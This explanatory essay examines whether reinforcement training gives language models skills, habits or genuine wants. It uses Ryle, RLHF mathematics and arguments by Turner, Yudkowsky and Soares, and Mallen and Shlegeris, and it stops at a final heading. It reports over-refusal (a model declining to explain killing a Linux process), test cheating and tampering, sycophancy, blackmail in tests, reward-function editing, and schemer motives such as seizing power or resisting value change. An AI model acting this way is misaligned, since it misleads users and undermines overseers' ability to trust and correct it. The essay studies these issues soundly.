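# Reinforced skills and reinforced motivations in trained neural networks

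## Skills, habits and wants, and what a reward changes in a network

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that produces text one small piece at a time. In one of the later stages of training, people or automated judges compare the network's answers, and an algorithm changes the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this change reinforcement, a term from the study of animal learning, and they call the score a reward.

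Reinforcement changes what a network does. Researchers disagree about whether it can also give a network anything that should be called a want, or only skills and habits. The answer matters for predicting behaviour outside training. A network uses a skill when a task requires it and repeats a habit when the trigger appears. A want would lead it to look for new ways of getting what it wants, including in situations its developers never thought to train on.

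In the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Nathan Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to run through the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A second says that this sounds stressful and that the reaction is normal, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing the one or two points that people should remember, and resting. Suppose that a rater prefers the second answer and that training rewards it. The answer is grammatical, addresses the request, gives usable advice and has a kind tone. It is also twice as long as the first, at 48 words against 24. Because the rewarded answer has all of these features, it is hard to tell which of them the reward strengthened and whether any became something the network wants.

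### Skill, habit and want

In chapter 5 of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished two kinds of disposition, capacities and tendencies. He argued that many of the words we use for minds describe dispositions, meaning what a person would do under given conditions rather than what is going on in him at the moment. A sleeping man can know French, for example. Saying that someone can do a thing roughly means denying that he is certain not to do it, while saying that he tends to do it means that he is likely to. A tendency therefore implies a capacity, but not the reverse, since a good swimmer may keep away from water for years.

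Ryle used a stricter sense of "can" for skills. A child who can tie a reef-knot produces one nearly every time the occasion requires it and the child is trying; an occasional reef-knot among random tangles does not count. Ordinary insults also distinguish capacities from tendencies. Ryle observed that people who fake a skill are charlatans, while people who fake motives or habits are hypocrites. A chatbot with sham medical knowledge would therefore be called a charlatan, and one that faked kindness would be called a hypocrite.

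Two categories are too few, however, because tendencies differ in kind. Ryle's examples of tendencies include a dog that gets mange in the summer, a man who puts on his right sock before his left, and a man who goes fishing whenever work and weather permit. The man with the socks does not do it on purpose and may be unable to say a minute later which sock went on first, whereas the angler thinks about fishing even when he is nowhere near a river. Finding that a language model tends to answer kindly shows that it can do so and that its next answer is likely to be kind too. It does not yet show whether the kindness is more like the first man's habit or the angler's desire to fish.

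Ryle's remarks on knots cover skills, wants and habits. He wrote that we ask how a person ties a clove-hitch, but why he wants to tie one or why he always ties granny-knots. A man mooring a boat has a skill if he can tie a clove-hitch when the situation calls for it. The limits of that skill show as the task gets harder, for example when the rope is frozen or it is dark. He has a habit if he ties a granny-knot whenever he has two loose ends in his hands. The situation triggers the response, regardless of how much he now values the result, so he will keep tying granny-knots even after agreeing that they slip.

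His wish to find the boat still there in the morning is a want, a state that selects actions for the outcome they are expected to bring and changes them when the outcome or the means to it change. If the ring on the quay has rusted through, he looks for a tree. If a friend offers to haul the boat into a shed, he leaves the rope alone. Someone who sees him wind the rope round a post would need to know what he would have done in other circumstances to say which dispositions produced the action.

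The outcome someone wants can be the activity itself. Ryle insisted that an angler does not fish to get a separate pleasure, and would not understand an offer of the pleasure without the fishing. The angler still has a want in the sense just given, because he will drive to another river if his own is closed. The same would be true of a person or a network that cared about being kind and expected nothing further from it.

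The definitions differ from Ryle's account on one point, because they treat a want as a state inside the system that selects actions. Ryle treated a statement about a disposition as a licence to predict and explain behaviour, an "inference-ticket", and denied that it reports a hidden cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, philosophers have long rejected the behaviourism they associate with him, and functionalism, the most widely accepted view in the philosophy of mind, kept what was worth keeping. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in producing behaviour and other states, and the definition of a want used here is of that kind. Saying that a system has a want is therefore a claim about its internal states, so evidence from those states, as well as from behaviour, can count for or against it.

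### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model writes fluently and has learned many facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base receives an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray line that begins with "search:" and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

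Developers next train the network on demonstrations. The task is still prediction, but the data now contains only examples of questions with good answers, so the network learns the form of an assistant's reply. It therefore has its fluency and much of its responsiveness before it receives any reward.

In preference training, the next stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the adjustment into two factors. One is the direction in which moving the weights would make a given answer more likely. The other is a single number for how good the answer was. The answer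 becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In practice the number is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the model's other answers to the same question.

At this stage a network could also go wrong by succeeding too well. The reward model is only an approximation to human judgement, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy trained on its scores alone may exploit its errors. (A policy is the trained network seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation.) Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

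average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and equals zero when they are identical. An algorithm can estimate it token by token, as the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old. If the policy now gives a word a probability of 0.2 where the starting model gave it 0.1, choosing that word costs about 0.69β. If the starting model gave it 0.0001, because the word makes no sense there, the cost is about 7.6β, eleven times as much.

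The KL penalty therefore protects fluency directly, whatever the raters judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term "to encourage coherence and topicality". According to the RLHF Book, too much optimisation can produce nonsensical or repetitive text, sudden changes of language, or too many special characters. The book also describes a second safeguard that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model, which mixes ordinary text prediction into the training objective.

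With the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. If the reward model scores a garbled sentence the same as a clean version, the garbled one stays as rare relative to the clean one as it was at the start. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a 2024 thesis, interprets this result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and credits the penalty with preventing collapse onto a narrow set of outputs.

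In *Lecture 10* of his course on these methods, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use software tools have dropped the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. His own group left it out after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. These systems learn largely from tasks whose results a program can check, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. The penalty remains the most common control when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, as it does for kindness.

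### What a reward strengthens

Suppose the model writes four answers to the panicking user. All four are grammatical, but only two are kind. The kind answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average is 0.5, and training pushes each kind answer up by 0.5 and each of the others down by 0.5. The pushes on grammar cancel because all four answers share it, while kindness is reinforced because it appears only in the answers that were pushed up.

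A short derivation makes this precise. Let an answer either have a feature or lack it, and let *p* be the probability that it has it. The network sets *p* through a number *s*, the logit, which can take any value and which a standard curve converts into a probability: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Write *R*₁ for the average reward of answers with the feature and *R*₀ for the average reward of answers without it. The expected reward is then

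*J* = *pR*₁ + (1 − *p*)*R*₀.

Assume for now that the feature is independent of all others and has a logit of its own, so that moving *s* leaves *R*₁ and *R*₀ alone. *J* changes with *p* at the rate *R*₁ − *R*₀, and *p* changes with *s* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives the push on the logit:

d*J*/d*s* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

Training algorithms never calculate this slope directly, because they have only individual answers and their rewards. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed why they still follow it. In his REINFORCE algorithm, a yes-or-no unit outputs *y* = 1 with probability *p* and *y* = 0 otherwise, and each weight then changes in proportion to the reward times (*y* − *p*) times the input on that weight. On average, outputs of 1 contribute *p*(1 − *p*)*R*₁ and outputs of 0 contribute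 −*p*(1 − *p*)*R*₀, which add up to the formula above. Williams proved more generally that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

Now let the reward be 1 if an answer is both grammatical and kind, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after the demonstrations 99 per cent of answers are grammatical and half are kind. Grammatical answers get an average reward of 0.5, since half of them are also kind, and ungrammatical answers get 0, so the push on grammar is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00495. Kind answers get an average reward of 0.99 and unkind answers get 0, so the push on kindness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.2475. This is 50 times the push on grammar, although grammar and kindness are equally necessary for the reward.

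| Share of answers that are grammatical | Share that are kind | Push on grammar | Push on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00495 | 0.2475 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

The ratio comes entirely from the two failure rates, 1 per cent for grammar and 50 per cent for kindness. When both features are at 0.5, the pushes are equal. The gap in visible behaviour in the first row is even wider, because a probability near 1 hardly responds to a change in its logit. One update of step size 1 would raise kindness from 0.50 to about 0.56 and grammar from 0.99 to about 0.99005. A reward mainly strengthens features that still vary between answers and affect the score, so grammar may gain almost nothing even if every reward depends on it.

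In the third row of the table, kindness is at only 1 per cent and gets a push of 0.0098, about a twenty-fifth of what it gets at 50 per cent, although nearly every answer has room to improve. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general form of this for whole networks. For any given question, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the two-thirds power of the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. (The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitively the network's outputs respond to its weights.) So if all the likely answers to a question score about equally badly, training by reward barely changes how the model answers it.

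Razin and colleagues also looked for the effect in two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of seven text-generation datasets, they found a considerable number of inputs where the average reward was poor and the rewards barely varied, and reward training did little to improve the outputs for those inputs. Training on demonstrations first helped, because it made better answers common enough for the reward to reinforce. For some datasets, demonstrations on 1 per cent of the inputs were enough for later reward training to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached with demonstrations on all of them. An assistant's kindness may therefore come from the demonstrations as much as from the reward, since a reward can do little to reinforce a manner that the model never adopts.

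### Shared weights and correlated features

Real networks don't have a separate logit for each feature, as the derivation assumed. The same weights are involved in grammar, tone and factual recall, so an update that favours one also changes the others. The size of that change depends on how much the weight changes that would favour each feature overlap. Suppose the overlap between kindness and grammar is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The total push on grammar is then its own 0.00495 plus a tenth of the push on kindness, which makes 0.0297, six times as much as before. With an overlap of −0.1, the total is −0.0198, so a reward that required good grammar would have made the grammar slightly worse. The drift penalty exists partly to stop such side effects from adding up.

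The damage can be large when training does not hold a model near its starting point. Lambert reports an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets from directions such as north and east, then had to use left and right instead. Training on demonstrations cut the accuracy of single steps under the new rule from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, destroying spatial reasoning the model already had. Training by reward raised it to 91.8 per cent. Lambert also cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked the KL drift from the original model (R² = 0.96), and in which training by reward tended to settle on solutions near that model even without a penalty. A network that learns from its own answers mostly changes how likely it is to do things it already does. Training by reward therefore causes real but often modest spillover,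 and the simple formula is a better guide to this kind of training than to training on demonstrations.

Correlation between features is the more serious difficulty for kindness. Suppose that raters care only about kindness, that half the answers are kind, and that 60 per cent of the kind answers but only 20 per cent of the others go along with a user's mistake. Answers that go along with the mistake then earn an average reward of 0.75, and answers that correct it earn 0.33. *R*₁ − *R*₀ is positive for agreement, so training makes agreement more common, although no rater asked for it.

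Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes at the expense of accuracy. They show that the direction of the drift depends on the covariance, under the starting model, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. For a yes-or-no feature, that covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀), the same expression as before, and its sign depends only on whether endorsing answers score higher on average than the rest. In the invented example, the covariance is 0.25 for kindness and 0.10 for agreement, so agreement would at first grow two fifths as fast as kindness, the trait the raters meant to reward. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration they considered.

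Reward does strengthen what varies, then, but imprecisely. The longer, kinder answer to the panicking user differed from its rival in length, warmth and advice, and the algorithm cannot determine from one comparison which of these the rater liked. Many comparisons narrow it down only to the extent that the features vary independently in the data. The RLHF Book describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model told a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert suggests that preference data can produce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

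### Why the formula leaves the kind of disposition open

The expression *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀) includes only the probabilities of outputs and their scores, with no term for what inside the network made an output likely. In Ryle's terms, a higher *p* is a stronger tendency, and there are many kinds of tendency.

Even skills can be hard to distinguish from habits and wants by looking at the rewards. When training on mathematics problems raises the share of correct answers, the network may have learned a new method, or it may now be using a method it already had more often. The reward rises in the same way in either case. Lambert holds that much of the gain from the later stages of training comes from drawing out abilities the base model already has. But he rejects the stronger claim that these stages teach only style, because base models trained by reward on mathematics learn to write long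 chains of reasoning and then do better across a range of reasoning tests.

Training a network with reward does not imply that the network wants reward. REINFORCE uses the reward after the network has produced an output, to scale the change in the weights. A language model in training need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all. Some networks might come to represent their reward and act for its sake, but that claim would need its own evidence.

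Two hypothetical networks might produce kind answers in different ways. In the first, words of distress trigger a sympathetic opening. The second estimates how the user will feel after each possible answer and favours the answers that leave the user calmer. If both give kind answers half the time, and raters score those answers alike, the rewards push both equally towards kindness. Training then strengthens whatever weights were producing the kind answers, which is a habit in the first network and a want in the second. The two would respond differently to a user who explains that sympathetic phrases make the panic worse, but if the training data includes no such user, the rewards will not reflect that difference.

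Early chat models supplied a real case of this sort. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert quotes a model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) because it is wrong to harm processes "or any other living being". Training had encouraged refusals of dangerous requests, and the model apparently refused this harmless one because it contained the word "kill". Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone, since the developers' data guidelines and the instructions given to the deployed model also played a part. Although the refusal looks like a habit, we can't tell from a single refusal, because a model that wanted to prevent harm and misread the request would have refused in the same words.

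## The view that reinforcement builds wants along with skills

We cannot tell from rewards alone whether training has strengthened a habit or a want. Still, several researchers have argued that training is likely to produce wants, because a network that steers towards an outcome will often get more reward than one that only reacts. Alex Turner based his argument on how reinforcement works, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares based theirs on what it takes to succeed at hard tasks. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris asked which patterns inside a network cause their own survival. These researchers differ on which wants they expect training to produce, and their arguments have different weak points.

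### Rewarding an agent for picking up trash

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about agents trained with policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE, Turner proposed treating reward as a schedule of reinforcement that builds mechanisms inside the agent. He thought most practitioners misread it as a measure of how good a state of the world is, such as a room with the trash put away. When a person rewards an agent for picking up trash, he wrote, training reinforces "trash-recognition and trash-seeking and trash-putting-away subroutines".

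Recognising trash is a skill, which might fail on a crumpled receipt in bad light. Putting trash away is another, and is harder when the bag is heavy or the bin is narrow. An agent could have both skills and still leave trash on the floor. Seeking trash is the candidate want, because it leads the agent to use those skills. An agent that seeks trash looks behind the sofa when there is none in sight and tries another bin when the usual one is full. If it does so because of where it expects the trash to end up, it has a want in the sense used here.

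Turner explained the process using the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which triggers credit assignment. This identifies the earlier thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. The person may have thought that seeing his friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby, and then raised a slice to his mouth. The same reward can strengthen the want, the belief and the motor skill.

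Under Williams's rule, a weight changes only to the extent that its input is active. Suppose, for example, that a single yes-or-no unit decides whether an agent grabs at what is in front of it, and that the agent starts by grabbing half the time. The room is always blue, and trash is in view on half of all occasions. The agent earns 1 when trash ends up in the bin, loses 1 when it grabs and no trash gets there, and gets 0 when it does nothing. On average, each occasion then adds 0.25 to the update for every active input's weight if grabbing would succeed, and subtracts 0.25 if grabbing would fail.

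| Input to the unit | Average push if the bin is always open | Average push if the bin is locked on a fifth of the occasions with trash |
|---|---|---|
| Trash is in view | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Grabbing is expected to put trash in the bin | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| The wall is blue | 0 | −0.050 |

Training can strengthen two connections that lead to grabbing trash. The connection from seeing the trash is a habit. The connection from expecting the trash to reach the bin is part of a want, and a full want would also connect that expectation to other actions, such as carrying the trash to another bin. When the bin is always open, the network sees trash and expects it to reach the bin on exactly the same occasions, so training strengthens both connections equally. If the bin is sometimes locked, the connection from the expected outcome grows a third faster than the habit. Varied training therefore favours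 the want, but only in a network that already predicts the outcome.

Turner asked why an agent would not learn early on to act for the sake of reward, and replied by asking why it would not learn to act for the sake of blue walls. In the example, the blue wall gains nothing because the penalty for grabbing at empty air is as large as the reward for success. Without that penalty, the wall would gain 0.125 like the other inputs. An expectation of reward would also gain if the agent already had one, but the rule does not create it.

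In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay, withdrawing the general claim that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before the reward. In the corrected text, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He also admitted that describing changes to a network's weights in English is risky. Real networks lack the labels given to the three inputs in the worked example, and the reinforced action may depend on a tangle of computations that our words don't describe.

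A critic could also object that using the phrase "trash-seeking" assumes the want it is supposed to explain. Turner's most detailed example of a reinforced routine is a rule for grabbing trash when a trash detector is active near the centre of the visual field, which is a habit rather than a want. Later in the essay he describes computations that steer the agent, across a broad range of situations, into a future where the trash has been put away. Those computations would amount to a want, but reinforcing the grabbing rule does not by itself turn the rule into a want.

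### Values that depend on context

Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student, tried to fill this gap with shard theory, an account of how people acquire values, which they also applied to AI. The research centre CHAI, where Turner held a postdoctoral post, summarised the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary defines a shard as an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and certain contexts activate. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, which triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and the person becomes more inclined towards friendship in similar situations.

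*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later assessment of the theory, describes another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab at the juice pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to model where it might be. Grabbing at a pouch within reach could be a habit. A baby with a model of the house can crawl to where it expects the juice to be and change course if someone has moved it. The same reward reinforces each step, and the later steps use abilities that the earlier ones did not.

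Such a want may still be active only in some contexts. Seeing the kitchen might make the baby start looking for juice, and the baby would then go where it expects to find some. With a habit, seeing the kitchen would trigger the movements themselves. Similarly, a language model could try to calm people who write to it in distress but have no such aim while editing code. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard covers any contextual influence on decisions, including both habits and wants, so finding a shard in a network would not show which of the two it had.

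Context also affects how coherent an AI's wants would be. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly pursue a single utility function or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory favours the second answer. Turner has since become less sure that language models will have even these desires. In a retrospective on his essay, he said he was "less wedded" to predicting which shards would form because he no longer expected trained networks to be agents in their own right. He expected the most important systems to use language models as tools, combined with other tools and supporting software.

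### Whether the want would be for reward

Many researchers accept that training can produce wants but think Turner was wrong about what a trained network would want. They argue that training selects for high reward, so a strong enough learner will come to pursue reward itself. Turner reports hearing this from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, at an alignment workshop. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, since training can select for high reward without producing a network that pursues it.

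Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His main reply to the argument from selection is that selecting for one thing also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

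Turner also considered an agent that knows a button delivers its reward. If past training has made it want trash put away, it can predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and leave the trash where it is, which gives it a reason not to press. This argument applies only to an agent that learned to want something else first, so Turner advised keeping the button away from agents too immature to foresee the effects of pressing it. Pope added that an agent might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values, out of a desire for control rather than reward.

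Some commenters object that even a simple training algorithm can produce a network containing its own learning or planning procedure, which may pursue reward. So the choice of algorithm does not rule out reward-seeking, though this does not establish that reward-seeking is the usual result. Olli Järviniemi, in a review posted under Turner's essay, agreed that reward is not by definition a network's goal but thought that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely. He counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of cheating on the tests for its code as a real case.

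Turner replied to arguments of this kind in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He argued that a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to do well on the task, whereas a reward optimizer would try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment designed to nudge Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials, which counts against a strong and general want for reward, at least in that model. But Turner acknowledged that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous.

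In 2022 Turner argued that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew what a reward was. He later made an important concession about language models. The concept of reward appears in their training text, so by his own account of reinforcement, they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still does not expect it from ordinary training. A commenter on the reply proposed an intermediate case, in which OpenAI's o3 model wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, even if that requires tampering with the tests. Such a model would not want the reward signal, but what it wants could be unsafe for much the same reasons.

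### Wanting as a product of success

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will produce one that wants things, because "wanting is an effective strategy for doing" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the book). They write in their online *Resources for Chapter 3* that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts as circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything.

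*The Road to Wanting*, part of the same online material, builds up to this in small steps. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported getting her to repeat this forty times. In another colony, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can probably treat a leak as something to stop by whatever means work, and look for different twigs if the first ones are rotten.

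Yudkowsky and Soares use two drivers to explain why training would favour such flexibility. One has memorised a list of turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station. The other has learned the street map and can plan a route between two points she has never driven between. Both reach the destination on a normal day, but only the second is likely to get there when a road closes. The benefit of planning grows gradually. If a little planning were useless without a human brain, they argue, mice would have kept brains as small as a spider's. Training can similarly reward each small improvement in foresight. In the trash example, a bin that was sometimes locked was enough to favour the outcome connection over the habit.

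Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion than the book's argument requires. He argues that general skills must come with a "proto-want", a desire to use them, because without it they would be useless and training would not teach them. He adds that training a model to succeed at one kind of task will make it want to succeed at others too. If so, learning almost any skill would involve acquiring wants. But an if-then rule can also bring a skill into use, as when a driver turns left whenever she sees the gas station. For tasks that rarely change, training may need to produce only a rule.

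Critics of Soares's earlier writing also argued that a system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome X without wanting X. If someone asked about a different outcome Y, they said, it would work that out instead. MIRI's *The Problem* replies that a system that completes long tasks in a surprising world needs both the machinery for planning and a disposition to keep using it when things go wrong. MIRI therefore calls solving problems over a long time horizon and goal-oriented behaviour "essentially the same thing". Its clearest example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way and never stops playing to win.

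The reply is convincing about persistence, but it does not show that a persistent system has a goal of its own, because a user may supply a new goal with every request. Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite evidence has the same limitation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o1 model, told to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, found that a server it needed had never been started. It discovered an open port, used it to start the server and completed the challenge. Nobody had trained it to do this, but its goal came from its instructions. The episode therefore shows that o1 could pursue an assigned goal flexibly, but not whether it wanted anything once the task was over.

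Giving a kind answer also puts much less pressure on a network than carrying out a break-in does. Replying to a panicking user takes one turn, which leaves no time for a plan to fail, so a standard sympathetic opening may receive nearly as much reward as an effort to calm the user down. An assistant that supported the same person over several weeks would meet more obstacles, and the argument from success would apply to it more strongly.

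### What a successful system would want

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that a system trained to do X will want X. Soares had argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that humans who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends passed on their genes without wanting to do so. This became visible once people invented birth control. Their book makes the same point about food. People who liked the taste of sugar found energy-rich food, and their descendants now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no nutritional value.

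*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* asks the reader to imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner, and most likely acquires a mixture of such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn red during training. An AI that liked bright colours might go on to paint the tractor, while one that liked approving looks would stop if the owner frowned.

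The argument implies that an assistant's years of friendly answers are weak evidence that it wants to help. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* therefore examines unusual cases. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that blackmailed people in test scenarios, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions. They give most weight to the delusions, because the models answer, when asked, that feeding a person's psychosis is harmful. They suggest that ChatGPT may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction, or even a certain upbeat rhythm in users' replies.

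These cases are good evidence that developers have not made models robustly kind. They are weaker evidence for strange wants, because the list compares that explanation only with reliable kindness. A network with no wants could encourage a delusion out of a habit of agreeing. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a model six hours into a conversation may have trouble accessing what it knows about psychosis, which would be a failure of skill. To support their view over these alternatives, someone would need to find a model that adapts its behaviour to get the satisfaction or the rhythm.

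### Which patterns cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris tried to put the competing predictions into a single framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Their model is about cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. The more the AI's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence that pattern has. In principle, a researcher could remove the pattern and measure the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, though Mallen and Shlegeris offer this only as an illustration. They say that training selects a pattern when it increases that pattern's influence.

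They call a pattern a motivation, or an X-seeker, if it "votes" for actions that it predicts will lead to X. To see how strongly training would select an X-seeker, they place X on a diagram of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Simplified, the main chain is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → later effects on the world.

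The arrow from reward to influence represents the training algorithm, which makes rewarded actions more likely and so strengthens the patterns that contributed to them. Deployment is the period when people use the AI. If pursuing X also raises an AI's reward, training will favour an AI that seeks X, wherever X sits on the chain. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for".

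They identify three groups of motivations that can do as well as possible under this scheme. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the chain, such as reward. Schemers want a later effect, for example as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and earn reward because they expect to need influence to achieve it. Kludges are mixtures of local motives, such as passing the tests in one context and pleasing the reward model in another, that together cover everything that earns reward in training.

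A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all behave alike in training if they were competent enough. The fitness-seeker takes the highest-reward action because that is what it wants, the schemer takes it as a means to another goal, and the kludge takes it because the motives that apply in that situation happen to favour it. They would differ in deployment, where a schemer might try to take power while a kludge carried on much as before. Developers could also look for differences by credibly offering a high reward for a harmful action. A reward-seeker would accept, but a model that wanted lasting influence would refuse, to avoid having that motivation trained away.

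### Four sources of a kind answer

The same reasoning applies to the user panicking about a presentation. At least four patterns could produce the kind answer that the raters preferred.

| What produces the kind answer | The outcome it is for | Where it could come apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Care for the user | The user is calmer and better prepared | It drops the sympathetic phrases for a user who says they make the panic worse |
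| Liking for approval | The user or rater is pleased | It praises slides that need rewriting |
| A wish to be selected | The pattern keeps its influence | It turns blunt if it expects developers to keep the blunter model |
| Plain habit | None | It comforts a user who has only pasted in an anxious line from a film script |

On the diagram, care and approval both come before the reward, and the wish to be selected comes just after it. A schemer could also be kind as a step towards some later aim. The habit is not directed at any outcome, but Mallen and Shlegeris could include it in a kludge as a pattern directed at a type of action.

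The raters' scores separate these sources only when they lead to different answers. Suppose that half of a network's answers come from care and half from a liking for approval, and that both give the same answer in 95 per cent of conversations. In the other 5 per cent, the user would rather not hear the truth, and the approval-seeking answer scores 0.4 higher. The average difference in reward is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the push towards approval is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. The push on kindness in the earlier example was 0.2475, about fifty times as much. Training would therefore increase kindness much faster than it changed the balance between the two motives, and that change would favour approval, which is also the direction of the drift that Shapira and colleagues analysed.

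Mallen and Shlegeris expect this pressure to work against the motives developers intend whenever the reward is flawed. It need not be decisive, because their account also includes a prior, meaning everything other than rewarded behaviour that makes some patterns more likely than others. Current language models still behave fairly close to how they learned to from text, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would be rewarded, so training can't reinforce them. If that text makes a caring assistant easy to imitate, care could start with an advantage. Other researchers develop this idea by treating the assistant as a character that training selects.

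Other parts of the prior favor different motives. A single general motive may take fewer parameters than many local ones, while a local rule is quicker to apply. General motives also help in unfamiliar training tasks, where an AI has no local rule yet but may still be able to work out what would earn reward. There are many more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking. Some take this as a reason to expect schemers, but a commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without explaining which ones neural networks tend to learn. The prior therefore does not settle the choice among the four sources of kindness.

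### What the model leaves out

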